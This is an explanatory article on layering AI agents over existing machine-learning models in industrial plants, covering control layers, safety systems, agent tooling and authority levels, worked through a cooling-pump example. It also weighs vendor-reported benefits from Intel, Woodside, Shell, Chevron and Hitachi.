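# Agentic AI on Top of Existing Machine-Learning Systems in Industrial Operations: Benefits and Safety Concerns

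## Industrial control systems and the predictive models already in use

Agentic AI in industrial operations means using AI agents to help run factories, refineries, power plants and utilities. Many already use statistical and machine-learning models to spot abnormal readings, predict equipment failures or forecast demand. An agent combines these models' outputs with manuals and maintenance records, then recommends an action, prepares one for approval or carries it out. This could make decisions quicker and better informed, but a wrong decision can damage equipment, release chemicals or injure people.

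An agent is software in which a model chooses the steps toward a goal. In most of these agents, that model is a large language model, a machine-learning model that takes in text and generates text in reply. The same question can bring different answers because engineers usually build some randomness into the output, according to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner bodies. The agent acts through tool calls, in which the model writes a structured request that names a function and its inputs, such as a request for one pump's temperatures over the past week. Ordinary software then runs the function and returns the result to the model as text. What an agent can do in a plant therefore depends on which tools engineers connect to it,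 since some tools only read data while others change values in a live system.

### The levels of a plant

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment, as distinct from office IT. Engineers commonly describe OT with the Purdue Model, which sorts a plant's functions into levels. A team under Theodore Williams at Purdue University published the model in 1992.

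The field devices at Level 0 are sensors, which measure temperature, pressure, flow or vibration, and actuators, such as valves and motors. The local controllers at Level 1, often rugged computers called programmable logic controllers, read the sensors and drive the actuators. Level 2 systems supervise a single process or production line, and operators use them to monitor it on screens and enter commands. A refinery or power station, where everything is on one site, usually has a distributed control system for this. A pipeline or electricity grid has a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, which collects readings from remote stations every few seconds in some networks and every minute in others.

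Level 3 covers the whole site. It includes the systems that manage production work and the historian, a database that stores the plant's time-stamped measurements. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks, where the company plans production, buys parts and keeps its accounts.

These levels describe what systems do, regardless of where the computers are. Mustard points out in *Excerpt #2*, from his book on industrial cybersecurity, that a historian on a cloud server is still at Level 3. Lower levels have to respond faster and plan over shorter periods. Mustard also draws from the model the design rule that each level must be able to run without the ones above it. A plant has to keep operating if it loses its business systems, its historian or its supervisory screens. If it loses local control, it must either continue to operate safely or shut down. By the same rule, a plant should be able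 to keep operating if it loses an agent at Level 3 or 4.

CISA places predictive machine-learning models mostly at Levels 0 to 3 and language models typically at Levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data that the company has exported from the OT network. Agents currently belong at roughly the same levels as language models, so they tend to start several levels away from valves and other physical equipment.

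Operational technology (OT) components last 10 to 15 years and sometimes longer, compared with three to five years for office IT, according to the 2023 guide to OT security from NIST, the US standards institute. Operators often have to schedule outages days or weeks ahead, and they usually can't just reboot a component that malfunctions. This makes it attractive to add new software on top of an existing plant without changing the controllers.

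### Setpoints and feedback control

The feedback loop is the basic unit of plant control. A sensor measures something, a controller compares the measurement with a target value (the setpoint), and an actuator adjusts the process to reduce the difference. The controllers that do this in normal operation make up the basic process control system.

*OperAItor* (2026), a study of agents on a simulated chemical plant, includes a small example with a reactor, a distillation column and eight controllers. Each controller regulates one measured variable and updates its output once a minute. One holds the reactor's temperature steady by adjusting the jacket heating, another holds the pressure by venting hydrogen, and a third holds the liquid level by changing the outlet flow. The other five do similar jobs on the column.

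Each controller works from the error, $e_k = SP_k - PV_k$, where $SP_k$ is the setpoint and $PV_k$ the measured value at step $k$. If the measurement lies within a narrow band around the setpoint, the controller treats the error as zero, which keeps the valve from chasing noise. Otherwise it computes its output from two terms. In textbook form:

$$u_k = b + K\left(e_k + \frac{\Delta t}{T}\sum_{j \le k} e_j\right)$$

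Here $b$ is the output at rest, $\Delta t$ is the time between updates, and $K$ and $T$ are tuning constants. The first term in the brackets responds to the present error. The second adds up past errors, so a small offset that persists will eventually move the valve. Engineers call this a proportional-integral controller. Adding a third term for the error's rate of change gives the PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, the most common type in the chemical industry according to *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025). PID control assumes roughly linear behaviour, which is acceptable for most chemical processes because they run close enough to a steady state, but it still performs badly if the constants are poorly tuned.

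Loops can also be stacked. In one common arrangement, an outer loop controls the reactor temperature by choosing the setpoint for the jacket temperature, and an inner loop holds the jacket at that setpoint. Changing the outer loop's setpoint affects every loop below it, which is why permission to change setpoints matters so much once agents are involved.

Many plants put model predictive control (MPC) above the PID loops. MPC uses a mathematical model of the process to look ahead. At every step it solves a problem of this form:

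$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \ell(x_i, u_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i)$$

The $x_i$ are the predicted states of the plant, the $u_i$ are the planned control moves, $f$ is the process model and $\ell$ is a penalty, for instance energy use plus distance from the target. Engineers add limits on temperatures, pressures and valve positions as further constraints. The controller applies only the first move of the plan, then solves the problem again with fresh measurements (*Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes*, 2023). MPC typically sends its results to the PID controllers as setpoints. It gets its own targets from a layer called real-time optimization, which makes economic decisions about production every few hours or days.

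The performance of model predictive control (MPC) depends on how accurate its process model is. A model fitted to data is generally accurate near the conditions the data came from, and *Integrated Online Monitoring and Adaptation of Process Model Predictive Controllers* (2026) describes how control gets worse when the plant moves away from those conditions. Engineers therefore have to keep checking the model against the plant and refitting it.

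Plants have long let model predictive control (MPC) make decisions without a person approving each one, but only within narrow bounds. Engineers choose in advance which variables it may adjust, specify the limits, and express the goal as a number. An agent that reads free text and chooses its own steps has no such bounds unless someone adds them.

### Alarms, trips and the separate safety system

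When a measurement drifts out of its normal range, an alarm alerts an operator to assess the situation or act. *Control systems*, guidance from the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), is old and undated, but its account of alarms is still sound. Each alarm should correspond to something an operator needs to do. During a serious upset, hundreds of alarms can arrive in a short time and make the important ones easy to miss, so HSE recommends filtering and prioritising alarms and temporarily suppressing repeats. HSE typically assumes that, even in a well-designed system, an operator fails to take the correct action one time in ten.

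Dangerous conditions therefore need automatic protection. A trip detects that the plant has passed a safe limit and forces it into a safe state, for example by closing a fuel valve. An interlock blocks an action that could create a hazard, whether the command comes from an operator or from the control system. In refineries, chemical plants and nuclear facilities, a safety instrumented system often performs these functions, using its own sensors, logic, and valves or switches.

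The safety system is kept apart from the basic process control system so that a single fault is unlikely to disable both. If a storage tank's level sensor sticks at 60 per cent, for example, the controller keeps filling the tank. If the high-level trip relies on the same sensor, it does not activate, and the tank overflows. HSE therefore counts a control system failure among the events that can start an accident, and does not count the control system as a defence against that accident. It recommends physically separating the two systems and, where needed, using different technology in each.

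Older safety systems were entirely separate from the control system, but NIST notes that some newer ones exchange data with it, and a single vendor's device may handle both control and safety. A fully separate safety system can still shut the plant down after an agent chooses a bad setpoint, but this protection is less reliable if the safety system shares a network with the agent's tools.

### Four kinds of existing model

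Control and protection systems respond to the plant's current state. The predictive models that companies have added over the years help people detect problems early, find their causes, or estimate quantities that no instrument measures often enough.

| Kind of model | Input | Output | Usual user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | Current readings from many sensors | A score, and a warning above a threshold | Control-room operator or reliability engineer |
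| Fault diagnosis | Readings around the abnormal event, often vibration | A probable fault type or location | Maintenance engineer |
| Remaining-useful-life prediction | The machine's history of readings and loads | Estimated time until failure | Maintenance planner |
| Soft sensor | Frequent readings such as temperature and flow | An estimate of a quantity such as composition | Process engineer, operator, sometimes a controller |

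An anomaly detector learns how measurements move together during normal operation. One standard method compresses each set of readings $x$ into a few underlying variables, reconstructs the readings from them as $\hat{x}$, and tracks the squared difference $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$. If a pump's motor draws more current while its flow falls, both values may stay inside their own alarm limits, so no ordinary alarm sounds. But the combination is unusual, so the squared difference grows. The detector needs no examples of failure, but it can't distinguish a failing pump from a harmless change of raw material that was absent from its training data.

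Fault diagnosis goes beyond detecting an abnormality to locating and identifying the fault. *Latent Variable Models in the Era of Industrial Big Data* (2022) describes a way to locate a fault by estimating how much each variable contributes to the abnormal score. This directs an engineer to the right part of the process, but it shows only where readings deviate, not why. To name the fault, such as a crack in a bearing's outer ring, a model usually needs labelled examples. *Toward Autonomous LLM-Based AI Agents for Predictive Maintenance* (Di Maggio, 2025), a review of the field, reports that neural networks achieve impressive accuracy on vibration signals from test benches. Applying such a model to another machine or to different operating conditions remains a problem.

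Remaining-useful-life models predict how long a machine will run before it fails. Their inputs are usually sequences of vibration, temperature and load measurements, which suit recurrent neural networks because the order of events matters. Complete histories that end in failure are rare because a well-run plant repairs its machines before they fail, and Di Maggio lists scarce and unbalanced training data among the main weaknesses of predictive maintenance in general. Some newer methods also estimate the uncertainty in their predictions, which helps because a figure such as 20 days is hard to plan with unless it comes with a range.

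Soft sensors estimate product quality between laboratory measurements. A plant can read temperature, pressure and flow every few seconds, but it may learn the composition or viscosity of its product only from laboratory samples, often 30 minutes apart, according to *The Value and Use of Data in Chemical Engineering Practice* (2022). To build a soft sensor, engineers pair past sensor readings from the historian with laboratory results and fit a regression model that estimates the results from the readings. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024) describes the practical work of choosing inputs from knowledge of the process, aligning data from instruments with different sampling rates, and checking that the estimates follow the trend of the laboratory data. Bad historical data leads to wrong quality estimates, and nobody may notice until the next laboratory result.

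### From a prediction to a decision

The output of these models has mostly gone to people. In CISA's examples, a model at Level 2 monitors equipment for early signs of trouble and alerts the operator that corrective action may be necessary, while a model at Level 3 uses historian data to predict when equipment will need maintenance. The result may appear as an alarm, a trend on a dashboard or a line in a weekly report. Some local controllers are exceptions and run small predictive models to balance loads or hold a safe state. HSE's old guidance already treated expert systems as support tools for operators, and any use of a learning system for direct process control as a novelty that needed its own risk assessment.

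If a model estimates that the bearing on a cooling-water pump has 20 days left, an operator or reliability engineer first decides whether to believe it, perhaps after checking the trend or going to look at the pump. If they believe it, someone raises a work order, the formal instruction to inspect, repair or replace equipment. A planner then has to schedule the job around the site's other activities.

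The planner's information is usually spread across several systems, according to the trade publication TechTarget. An asset-management system holds the machine's history, maintenance schedule and open work orders. The company's business software tracks spare-parts stock and purchasing, a field-service system shows which technicians are free, and production systems hold work instructions and safety steps. Before anyone opens the pump, the permit process also requires a responsible person to confirm that the crew has isolated it from power and pressure and that no other job nearby makes the work dangerous.

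A remaining-useful-life model has no input for a large order due on day 15, a replacement bearing with a six-week delivery time, or a standby pump that another crew has already taken apart. Even if its 20-day estimate were exactly right, the planner would still have to choose between stopping production early, running the pump more gently until the part arrives, and delaying the other crew's job, and then find the right procedure and permit.

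## How an agent is connected to existing models

An agent layer connects a language model to the systems that a maintenance planner would otherwise open one by one. The existing models keep the same sensor inputs and training. Engineers add tools around these models and a way to choose which tool to call next.

| Part | What it receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapper around an existing model | An equipment name and a time range | The model's score, fault class or estimate |
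| Historian connection | Names of measurements, start and end times | A file of readings and a short summary |
| Search of manuals and records | A question, or sometimes a sensor signal | The closest passages, notes or work orders |
| Knowledge graph | A query about how equipment is related | A list, a count or a chain of connections |
| Planner | A request in words and descriptions of the tools | The next call, or a whole list of calls |
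| Work-order connection | Completed fields | A record number or an error message |
| Control-system connection | The name of a setpoint and a new value | Acceptance or rejection |

A maintenance agent can do without the control-system connection, and many do.

### Wrapping models and records as tools

A wrapper is a short program that gives an existing model a name, a written description and a list of inputs. The language model uses the description to choose when to call the existing model, so a careless description can lead to misuse even if the existing model is good. If the description reads "predicts the remaining life of pumps" but the training data came from one make of pump, the agent has no way to detect this limit.

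Zhou and Patel (2026), in *An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance*, built such tools at IBM using data from 11 chillers, which cool water. Their functions retrieve work orders, count how often each failure recurs, and turn alerts into recommended repairs. They also put the plant's records into "business objects", data structures with built-in checks on their fields and a text form for the language model. Because the old work orders were unlabelled and full of jargon, Zhou and Patel used a language model and an ISO standard to draw up 137 failure and maintenance codes, then labelled the records with them.

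Their agent acts by writing Python code that combines several functions. This is more flexible than filling in one request at a time, but also more fragile. *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a set of test tasks for maintenance agents, found that generated code failed at run time more often than calls to predefined functions.

Each wrapper is extra software to maintain. Di Maggio discusses the Model Context Protocol, a common format for describing and calling tools. With a shared format, engineers can write one wrapper for a vibration model and use it with several agents.

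### Measurements, past repairs and equipment relations

Sensor readings are usually too large to give to a language model directly. In *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Löwenmark, Strömbergsson and colleagues (2025) worked with vibration data from a paper machine. Each 6.4-second recording holds 8,192 values, and the system normally stores four recordings a day for each signal, or about 160,000 values in five days. The language models they considered could take in 128,000 to 200,000 tokens (word fragments) at once. Each value needs at least one token, so one signal could fill most or all of that space within a week.

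Agents therefore tend to work with summaries and file locations. In *AssetOpsBench*, which simulates a data centre's cooling equipment using real records, each specialist agent takes one line of text and returns a structured record. In one printed example, the sensor agent received a request for three hours of water temperatures from July 2016 and returned the number of readings, their dates and the location of a file containing them. The returned dates ran from March to April 2025, and the message was "found 25 observations". The mismatch may be just an error in the example, but an agent that used only the message would continue with the wrong data.

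Manuals, repair notes and old work orders come in through retrieval, which searches a store of documents and gives the closest matches to the language model. Löwenmark and colleagues extended this to signals by linking analysts' notes to the vibration recordings made around the same time. A new recording can then serve as the search query. They rescale each frequency spectrum by shaft speed, so that a fault's pattern appears in the same place at any speed, and compare the new spectrum $s$ with a stored one $s'$:

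$$\text{similarity}(s,s') = \frac{s \cdot s'}{\lVert s\rVert\,\lVert s'\rVert}$$

A value near 1 means the two have almost the same shape. The agent receives the notes attached to the closest recordings and infers the fault from them.

Two of their examples were recordings from the same sensor on the same roller, taken one day apart, after an analyst had noted early damage to a bearing's outer ring. The closest match for one recording had a note about replacing a bearing, while the match for the second had a note about replacing a sensor. The second recording showed weaker signs of the fault, so its match probably reflected similar background noise. An agent relying on a single recording could have reached either diagnosis, depending on which of the two it used.

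Some questions are about how things are connected, such as which other pumps use a particular bearing or which machines lose cooling if a pump stops. A knowledge graph stores equipment, sensors, failure modes, work orders, spare parts and suppliers as points, with named links between them. In *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations*, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026) had the language model write a database query, which the graph software ran to follow links and count results. If the query failed, the model received the error message and could try once more. They report far better results than when a model works through the raw records itself, though their company makes the database they used.

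People still have to build the graph. The benchmark's files didn't state which equipment depended on which, so Mandarapu and Kunkunuru added those links themselves. Where facts were missing, they let a language model add them to the graph, tagged as model-written. Without the tag, an engineer couldn't tell whether a failure mode came from the plant's records or from a model.

### Two ways of coordinating the calls

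Patel and colleagues built two common coordination patterns and ran the same tasks through both. In the supervisor pattern, one agent calls a specialist, reads its answer, and only then chooses the next call. If $M_t$ is the supervisor's memory at step $t$, the language model $\pi$ chooses a specialist $a_t$ and a task $\tau_t$ from it:

$$(a_t,\tau_t)=\pi(M_t), \qquad M_{t+1}=M_t \cup \{\text{summary of } a_t(\tau_t)\}$$

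The loop ends when the supervisor decides it is finished or reaches a step limit.

In the planner pattern, the model writes the whole sequence from the user's request $q$ before anything runs:

$$(a_1,\tau_1),\dots,(a_n,\tau_n)=\pi(q)$$

Each step in the plan specifies a task, a specialist, the earlier steps it depends on and the expected output. A second language model reviews the plan and marks it valid or invalid. An orchestrator then runs the steps, passing results from earlier steps to later ones through a shared memory, and a final component writes the answer.

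With a planner, an engineer can read the full plan before any tool runs, which is harder when each call depends on the previous result. But a fixed plan is hard to adjust when a result is unexpected. One of the benchmark's tasks is to forecast energy use for a chiller whose recent power readings are all zero because it was switched off. The correct response is that there isn't enough data. A supervisor can check the readings before it calls the forecasting agent, whereas a planner has already included the forecast in its plan.

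On tasks that needed several specialists, GPT-4.1 averaged 6.4 steps and 218 seconds as a supervisor, compared with 2.9 steps and 180 seconds with a planner. Llama 4 Maverick also used slightly fewer steps with a planner, but it took longer, at 377 seconds compared with 137 as a supervisor. These are older models, so the exact times matter less than the comparison. A delay of a few minutes is negligible for a bearing that has weeks left before it fails, but far too long for a control loop that updates every minute.

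GPT-4.1's plans were also almost as long for simple tasks (2.6 steps) as for complex ones. Patel and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to over-plan simple tasks. It could equally mean that the model under-planned complex ones, since the best completion rate was also lower with a planner. The supervisor pattern improved further when the researchers let specialists ask the supervisor to clarify a request instead of guessing what it meant.

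### A cooling-water pump, step by step

The cooling-water pump, P-201, shows how these parts work together. The example is invented, but its steps resemble those in the systems above. A vibration model monitors the pump's bearing, and this morning it produced an anomaly score of 0.87, above the alert threshold of 0.70. A second model estimates that the bearing has 20 days left, with a likely range of 13 to 29.

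The wrapper turns the model's figures into a sentence for the agent. If that sentence is "P-201 bearing abnormal, about 20 days remaining", it omits the range around the estimate, and the agent may schedule a repair for day 18 without any sign that this is risky. The engineer who writes the wrapper can keep the range in the sentence so that the agent has this information.

A supervisor agent now requests three months of readings. The historian tool saves them to a file and returns a summary showing that vibration has risen from 2.1 to 4.6 millimetres per second in five weeks, the bearing is 6 degrees warmer, and the pump's speed has hardly changed. The tool has again turned numbers into text, and whoever programmed the summary chose which numbers to include. A three-month average would have hidden most of the rise in vibration.

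The agent searches the repair history and finds that the bearing was replaced 26 months ago and the coupling was realigned eight months ago. It then proposes a cause: "Probable outer-ring wear, possibly from misalignment. Alternative: sensor fault." The agent generates this diagnosis from existing text, without any new measurement. False alarms often come from faulty sensors and cables, so it also requests readings from a second sensor on the same bearing, and they show the same rise.

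*An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (2025) describes a similar step for machines that process long sheets of material. Its monitoring agent raises a warning when performance moves more than two standard deviations from its baseline:

$$\lVert P(t)-P_{\text{baseline}}\rVert_2 > 2\sigma_{\text{baseline}}$$

The agent then compares the pattern with known failures and lists possible causes, each with a confidence score. It also separates problems that the controller can correct from those that need a repair. An engineer can repeat the calculation behind the warning, but the agent assigns confidence scores by judging the strength of the evidence, so a score of 0.8 for bearing wear is harder to interpret. It doesn't mean that the diagnosis is right eight times in ten unless someone has compared such scores with what technicians later found.

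The agent next queries the knowledge graph for a spare for the pump. The site has one in stock but has reserved it for another pump's overhaul in two months. Delivery takes six weeks, so a replacement ordered now would arrive before the overhaul.

The production schedule shows an eight-hour stop for a product change on day 11, before the large order on day 15. Earlier jobs of this kind took about six hours. Other equipment still needs cooling water during the stop, so the standby pump has to run. The crew working on that pump expects to finish on day 9, so day 11 works if they are on time.

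The agent drafts a work order with the equipment, probable fault, priority, parts, date, procedure and permits the crew will need. Earlier tool calls only read data, while saving the draft changes a record, though nobody has to act on it yet. Reserving the bearing affects other work immediately, because it makes the part unavailable for the other pump's overhaul even if the planner later rejects the draft. When the planner releases the work order, it commits the crew to the job and production to a scheduled stop.

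The agent might also suggest running the pump more slowly until day 11. If it were connected to the control system, it could change the speed setpoint itself, and its text output would change the pump's speed within seconds unless a validation gate blocked it.

The planner here sees only the finished draft. Molinaroli College of Engineering and Computing's *AI that assists, not replaces* describes a different arrangement by Thor Wuest and Mojtaba Farahani at the University of South Carolina, in which a human expert checks each step's results before the agents continue. These checks would catch a missing range or a poor match much earlier but also use up some of the time the agents save.

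### Levels of authority

An agent's level of authority is what it may do without a person. The same pump can illustrate four levels.

| Level | What the agent does | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Reports the rising vibration and past repairs | Read only |
| Recommend | Proposes a new bearing on day 11 | Read only |
| Prepare an action for approval | Saves a draft work order for the planner to release | Write access to drafts |
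| Act within limits | Releases the work order, or lowers the pump's speed within a set range | Write access to live work orders or setpoints |

Löwenmark and colleagues propose four levels of assistance for condition monitoring, which they divide by task:

1. The agent finds past cases and helps to manage alarms and reports.
2. It diagnoses a fault when an analyst requests it.
3. It generates and checks alarms for an analyst to confirm.
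4. It writes maintenance reports automatically for familiar, repetitive faults.

They consider level 1 the most mature because it needs no signal analysis, and they would accept level 4 only after analysts have verified its reports in field tests. The biggest change is probably from level 2 to level 3, where the agent starts analysing data continuously instead of waiting for a question. Even level 4 gives the agent no control over the process, so the whole scale fits within the first three rows of the table.

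Krans and Idzikowski, two engineers at an industrial controls company, describe in *Agentic AI in OT* (2026) a progression from monitoring and notification to recommendation and finally autonomy, where an agent rewrites control logic in real time. They say that most industrial deployments are still in the earliest phase, but give no survey data. Di Maggio reaches a compatible conclusion from the research literature, that agents are useful in the near term for informing and supporting decisions, and that higher autonomy should wait for stronger safety evidence.

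Autonomy scales from office IT need some adjustment for industrial plants. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) defines five levels, from fully manual to "governed autonomous". At the second-highest level, software decides alone within predefined, reversible limits. An IT team can often undo a bad configuration change, but returning a plant setpoint to its old value doesn't recover a batch that has already overheated. Whether an action is reversible depends on the equipment and the moment, so it makes more sense to set authority for each action than for the agent as a whole.

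### Influence without write access

An agent that can't change any live system may still determine what people do. At the plants that Löwenmark and colleagues studied, analysts considered fewer than 20% of alarms informative, which makes it attractive to have an agent rank the alarms. But if there are 60 alarms and the analyst has time for 25, ranking an alarm about a worn pump bearing fortieth has much the same effect as deleting it, because the analyst won't reach it and the bearing will continue to wear.

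Default values have a less noticeable effect. If the draft work order already has "medium" in the priority field, a busy planner may leave it there. A default fault code can also affect later work, because Zhou and Patel use codes from past work orders to find recurring failures and predict future jobs. If a technician accepts "bearing wear" when the real problem was misalignment, the next recommendation will be based partly on the wrong code.

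Some recommendations affect much more than others. Krans and Idzikowski describe an agent that detects that failures correlate with operating cycles rather than elapsed time, and recommends changing the maintenance schedule to match. An operator reviews the evidence and decides whether to approve the change, but that one approval changes the timing of every later service, whereas approving the pump's work order affects one bearing.

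Suppressed alarms are the hardest to supervise because they leave an analyst nothing to confirm. At Level 3 of Löwenmark and colleagues' scheme, the analyst confirms alarms, but the agent can discard redundant ones for faults the system has already detected. If the agent mistakes the pump's rising vibration for a repeat of an old sensor fault, no recommendation or draft work order will appear, and the planner won't know there was a decision to make.

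## Claimed and measured benefits

An agent mostly works from measurements that the plant already collects, so its value must come largely from what people do after an alert. It could speed up decisions, reduce time spent searching for information, sort alerts that nobody reads, schedule repairs around parts availability and production, or give less experienced staff access to what experts know. Companies have published many figures on such gains, nearly all from companies that built or sell the system. Most of these figures describe the combined effect of several changes, including the agent.

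### Where the gains could come from

Staff lose time switching between programs. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, estimates in *Intelligent alarm management for power and utilities using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* that finding the root cause of a disturbance at a utility typically takes 25 to 40 minutes and involves querying three or four applications. AWS sells tools for building agents, so it has an interest in a high estimate. A delay of half an hour matters much more when a disturbance is spreading through a grid than when a bearing is slowly wearing out.

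Sorting alerts could matter more, because the analysts in Löwenmark and colleagues' study found few alarms informative. The clearest before-and-after figures come from online services, where *Bian Que* (2026) compares the month before a company introduced agents with the six months after. For every 100 alerts before the change there were 25 afterwards, and the share that needed no action fell from 80% to 15%. The number that needed action therefore barely changed, from 20 to about 21, while the number that didn't fell from 80 to about 4. This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the agents never held back a real problem.

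Some of that fall came from earlier checks in the same system, which caught unstable software releases and slowly failing services before they set off alerts. The rest came from an agent that classified alerts and suppressed the useless ones. *Bian Que* does not give separate figures for the two. The agent also named the right cause 80% of the time, and the average time to repair a fault fell by more than half.

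A refinery can get a similar reduction from ordinary alarm management. Oil & Gas Journal's *Digitalization paying off for Rompetrol’s Petromidia refinery* describes how engineers in Romania used dashboards to find the alarms that sounded most often or stayed on during normal operation, then revised their limits, priorities and suppression rules. Emerson, which supplied the software, reports that alarms fell from more than 2 million a month to fewer than 50,000. The article does not mention an agent. If a plant has never done this work, an agent could get the credit for a gain that better alarm settings alone would have produced.

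Coordination is harder to get from a dashboard. *Industrial Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agents in manufacturing, describes maintenance agents that turn remaining-life predictions into schedules and arrange spare parts and crews to match. TechTarget considers such coordination the realistic near-term use, for example sending a technician who already has a similar job nearby. The savings could far exceed the search time. If a crew opens P-201 on day 11 and the right bearing isn't there, the plant has used its planned stop and needs another.

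Expert knowledge matters most for rare, difficult tasks. *Artificial Intelligence*, a page on the website of the Australian gas producer Woodside, describes Startup Advisor, a tool for plants that liquefy natural gas. It guides operators through each step of a start-up and compares the plant's performance with a proven standard. Woodside has used it in live operations and reports that control-room staff endorse it, but gives no figures for start-up times or errors.

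### Intel's factory utilities

Intel has published more numbers than most companies. Its paper *From Automation to Autonomy* (Bradley, Athawale and Sampathkumaran, 2026) describes work on the water, cooling and exhaust systems of its chip factories. The ultrapure water used there must contain less than 0.7 parts per billion of organic carbon. If the level is higher, the factory may have to stop lithography, the step that prints circuits on the wafers.

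Bradley and colleagues claim 30% faster anomaly detection in ultrapure water, 15 to 20% less work for technicians, and more than 120,000 working hours saved a year at Intel. They give the baseline as "traditional automation systems" but don't explain how Intel made the measurements. It is hard to credit agents with much of the gain, because the paper was published in January 2026 and Intel places the introduction of agents in "2026 onward". Intel had brought its data together in 2023 and 2024 and begun testing predictive models in 2024.

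| Intel's figure | Most likely source of the gain |
|---|---|
| 30% faster anomaly detection in ultrapure water | Predictive models |
| Water-quality forecasts 90 days ahead instead of 30 | Predictive models |
| 82% lower false positive rate in water monitoring | Predictive models |
| 15% better energy efficiency in chilled-water systems | Digital twins combined with learned models |
| More than 120,000 hours saved a year | Shared data in one analytics application |
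| 15–20% less technician workload | Automatic work orders, with or without an agent |

Bradley and colleagues put the hours saved at "more than 120,000" in their summary but "up to 120,000" in their detailed account, where they attribute the saving to automation and less time looking up data. At 2,000 hours a year per job, 120,000 hours would equal about 60 full-time jobs.

The workload figure is the one most plausibly due to an agent, but simpler automation could also explain it. Intel's system generates a work order when a machine's predicted remaining life falls below a threshold that allows for delivery times. For instance, if the resin that purifies the water takes 14 days to arrive, the system acts 21 days before the predicted failure. An engineer could write this as a fixed rule, "draft an order once the remaining life is no more than the delivery time plus seven days", without using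 a language model.

Intel's agents are meant to do more than apply such a rule. One gathers manuals and maintenance history, and another proposes causes and requests evidence. A planner then checks parts and scheduling conflicts before another agent drafts the work order. A person has to approve the draft, so the agents' authority here is to prepare an action for approval. The design also includes a connection for changing setpoints and requires human approval for chemical, electrical and environmental actions.

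### Agents on top of long-running monitoring

In October 2026, Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and HPE announced agents for control-system monitoring, cybersecurity and energy use. The agents run on servers at the plant, which keeps sensitive data on site and avoids some cloud costs. Schneider Electric (2026) says the agents' practical application "can already be seen" at companies such as CMPC Chile, a pulp and paper producer.

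For the past three years, CMPC has used Schneider Electric's older monitoring system, which tracks the health of control systems, servers, workstations and network switches. It helps specialists find problems earlier and set maintenance priorities. Agents are a future step for CMPC. Its digital and process manager speaks of their "significant potential" and wants people to keep control of critical decisions, although Schneider designed the agents to be able to start corrective actions as well as recommend them. The announcement contains no performance figures for either system.

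Shell is building on a much larger existing system. By 2022 it was running nearly 11,000 machine-learning models that made over 15 million predictions a day, according to an announcement on Business Wire. Its supplier C3 AI (2026) says the programme now covers more than 13,000 pieces of equipment. Under an agreement announced in June 2026, Shell will add agents that look for root causes and propose remedies. C3 AI's president credits predictive maintenance with "hundreds of millions of dollars in economic value", but the company made that claim as the agents were being introduced, so any such value must come mostly from the older models.

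Chevron tested UptimeAI's agents in a pilot before signing a three-year agreement, which UptimeAI (2026) announced in November 2026. The agents diagnose equipment problems and recommend what to do, with the goal of reducing the time decisions take from days or weeks to hours. The announcement doesn't include the pilot results, though a Chevron engineer credits them with giving the company the confidence to go ahead. Chevron's decision to sign after seeing those results is some evidence that the tool is useful, but it doesn't show how large the benefit is.

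Chemical Processing's *Honeywell Launches AI Platform at Dangote Refinery* reports Honeywell's estimate that the platform will bring the Nigerian refinery more than US$60 million a year in gross benefits, before subtracting the platform's cost. The platform is meant to help engineers find bottlenecks and assess possible changes. Honeywell made the estimate before deployment, and the figure is preliminary and assumes full capacity.

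### Woodside's maintenance savings

Woodside has given dollar figures for the savings it expects from agents already in use. iTnews' *Woodside Energy reveals financial ROI for its AI-optimised maintenance* describes two tools. Maint Assist helps field crews write accurate maintenance requests, and Maint Intel helps decide whether the work is needed and when to do it. Paa-Joe Akoto-Ampaw, a Woodside executive, told an industry meeting in September that the company was targeting US$7.5 million in savings this year and would reach it. He put the savings over the life of its assets at about US$50 million. AWS, which provides the underlying software, also presents both figures as targets.

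For the offshore Angel platform, Woodside reports that Maint Intel identified a potential 15% reduction in maintenance hours "year-on-year, for the next five years". This is a projection, and its wording is ambiguous. If each cut applies to the previous year's total, annual hours would be 56% lower by the fifth year, since $1 - 0.85^5 \approx 0.56$. If the phrase means 15% below today's level in each of the five years, the saving is far smaller.

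According to Woodside's *Right fix at right time*, the tool uses AI to read maintenance records and identify how equipment has failed. Statistical models then use this information to recommend how often to service each item. P-201's agent instead interprets a statistical model's output. Woodside's saving seems to come from combining the AI with the statistical models, and it would be difficult to determine how much each contributes.

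Woodside also cut the processing time for these models from five days to under two hours, which makes it practical to repeat the analysis whenever records change. This gain is narrower than the fall in maintenance hours but easier to judge. Doing less maintenance saves money immediately, while any extra failures may take years to appear, so the company would need to track both savings and failures before calling the reduction a benefit.

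### Hitachi's diagnosis agents

Hitachi (2025) announced a trial of an AI agent with Daikin, the air-conditioning manufacturer, at a factory in Sakai, Japan, in April 2025. The agent proposes causes and remedies for equipment faults to a maintenance engineer, who decides what to do. Hitachi promised answers in under 10 seconds with more than 90% accuracy. Cooling Post reports that both figures came from a proof of concept done before the factory trial.

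Hitachi later reported that general-purpose AI found the correct cause 67% of the time and the specialised agent more than 90%. The agent probably did better because Daikin had converted its equipment drawings into a knowledge graph and combined them with maintenance records, which gave it better plant knowledge. The result is useful evidence for building such a graph, but it doesn't measure how much the agent improves on Daikin's engineers working with their usual tools. Yoshimura (2026), in slides for a NIST workshop, lists a further joint test with Mitsubishi Chemical in December 2025, on troubleshooting in chemical plants.

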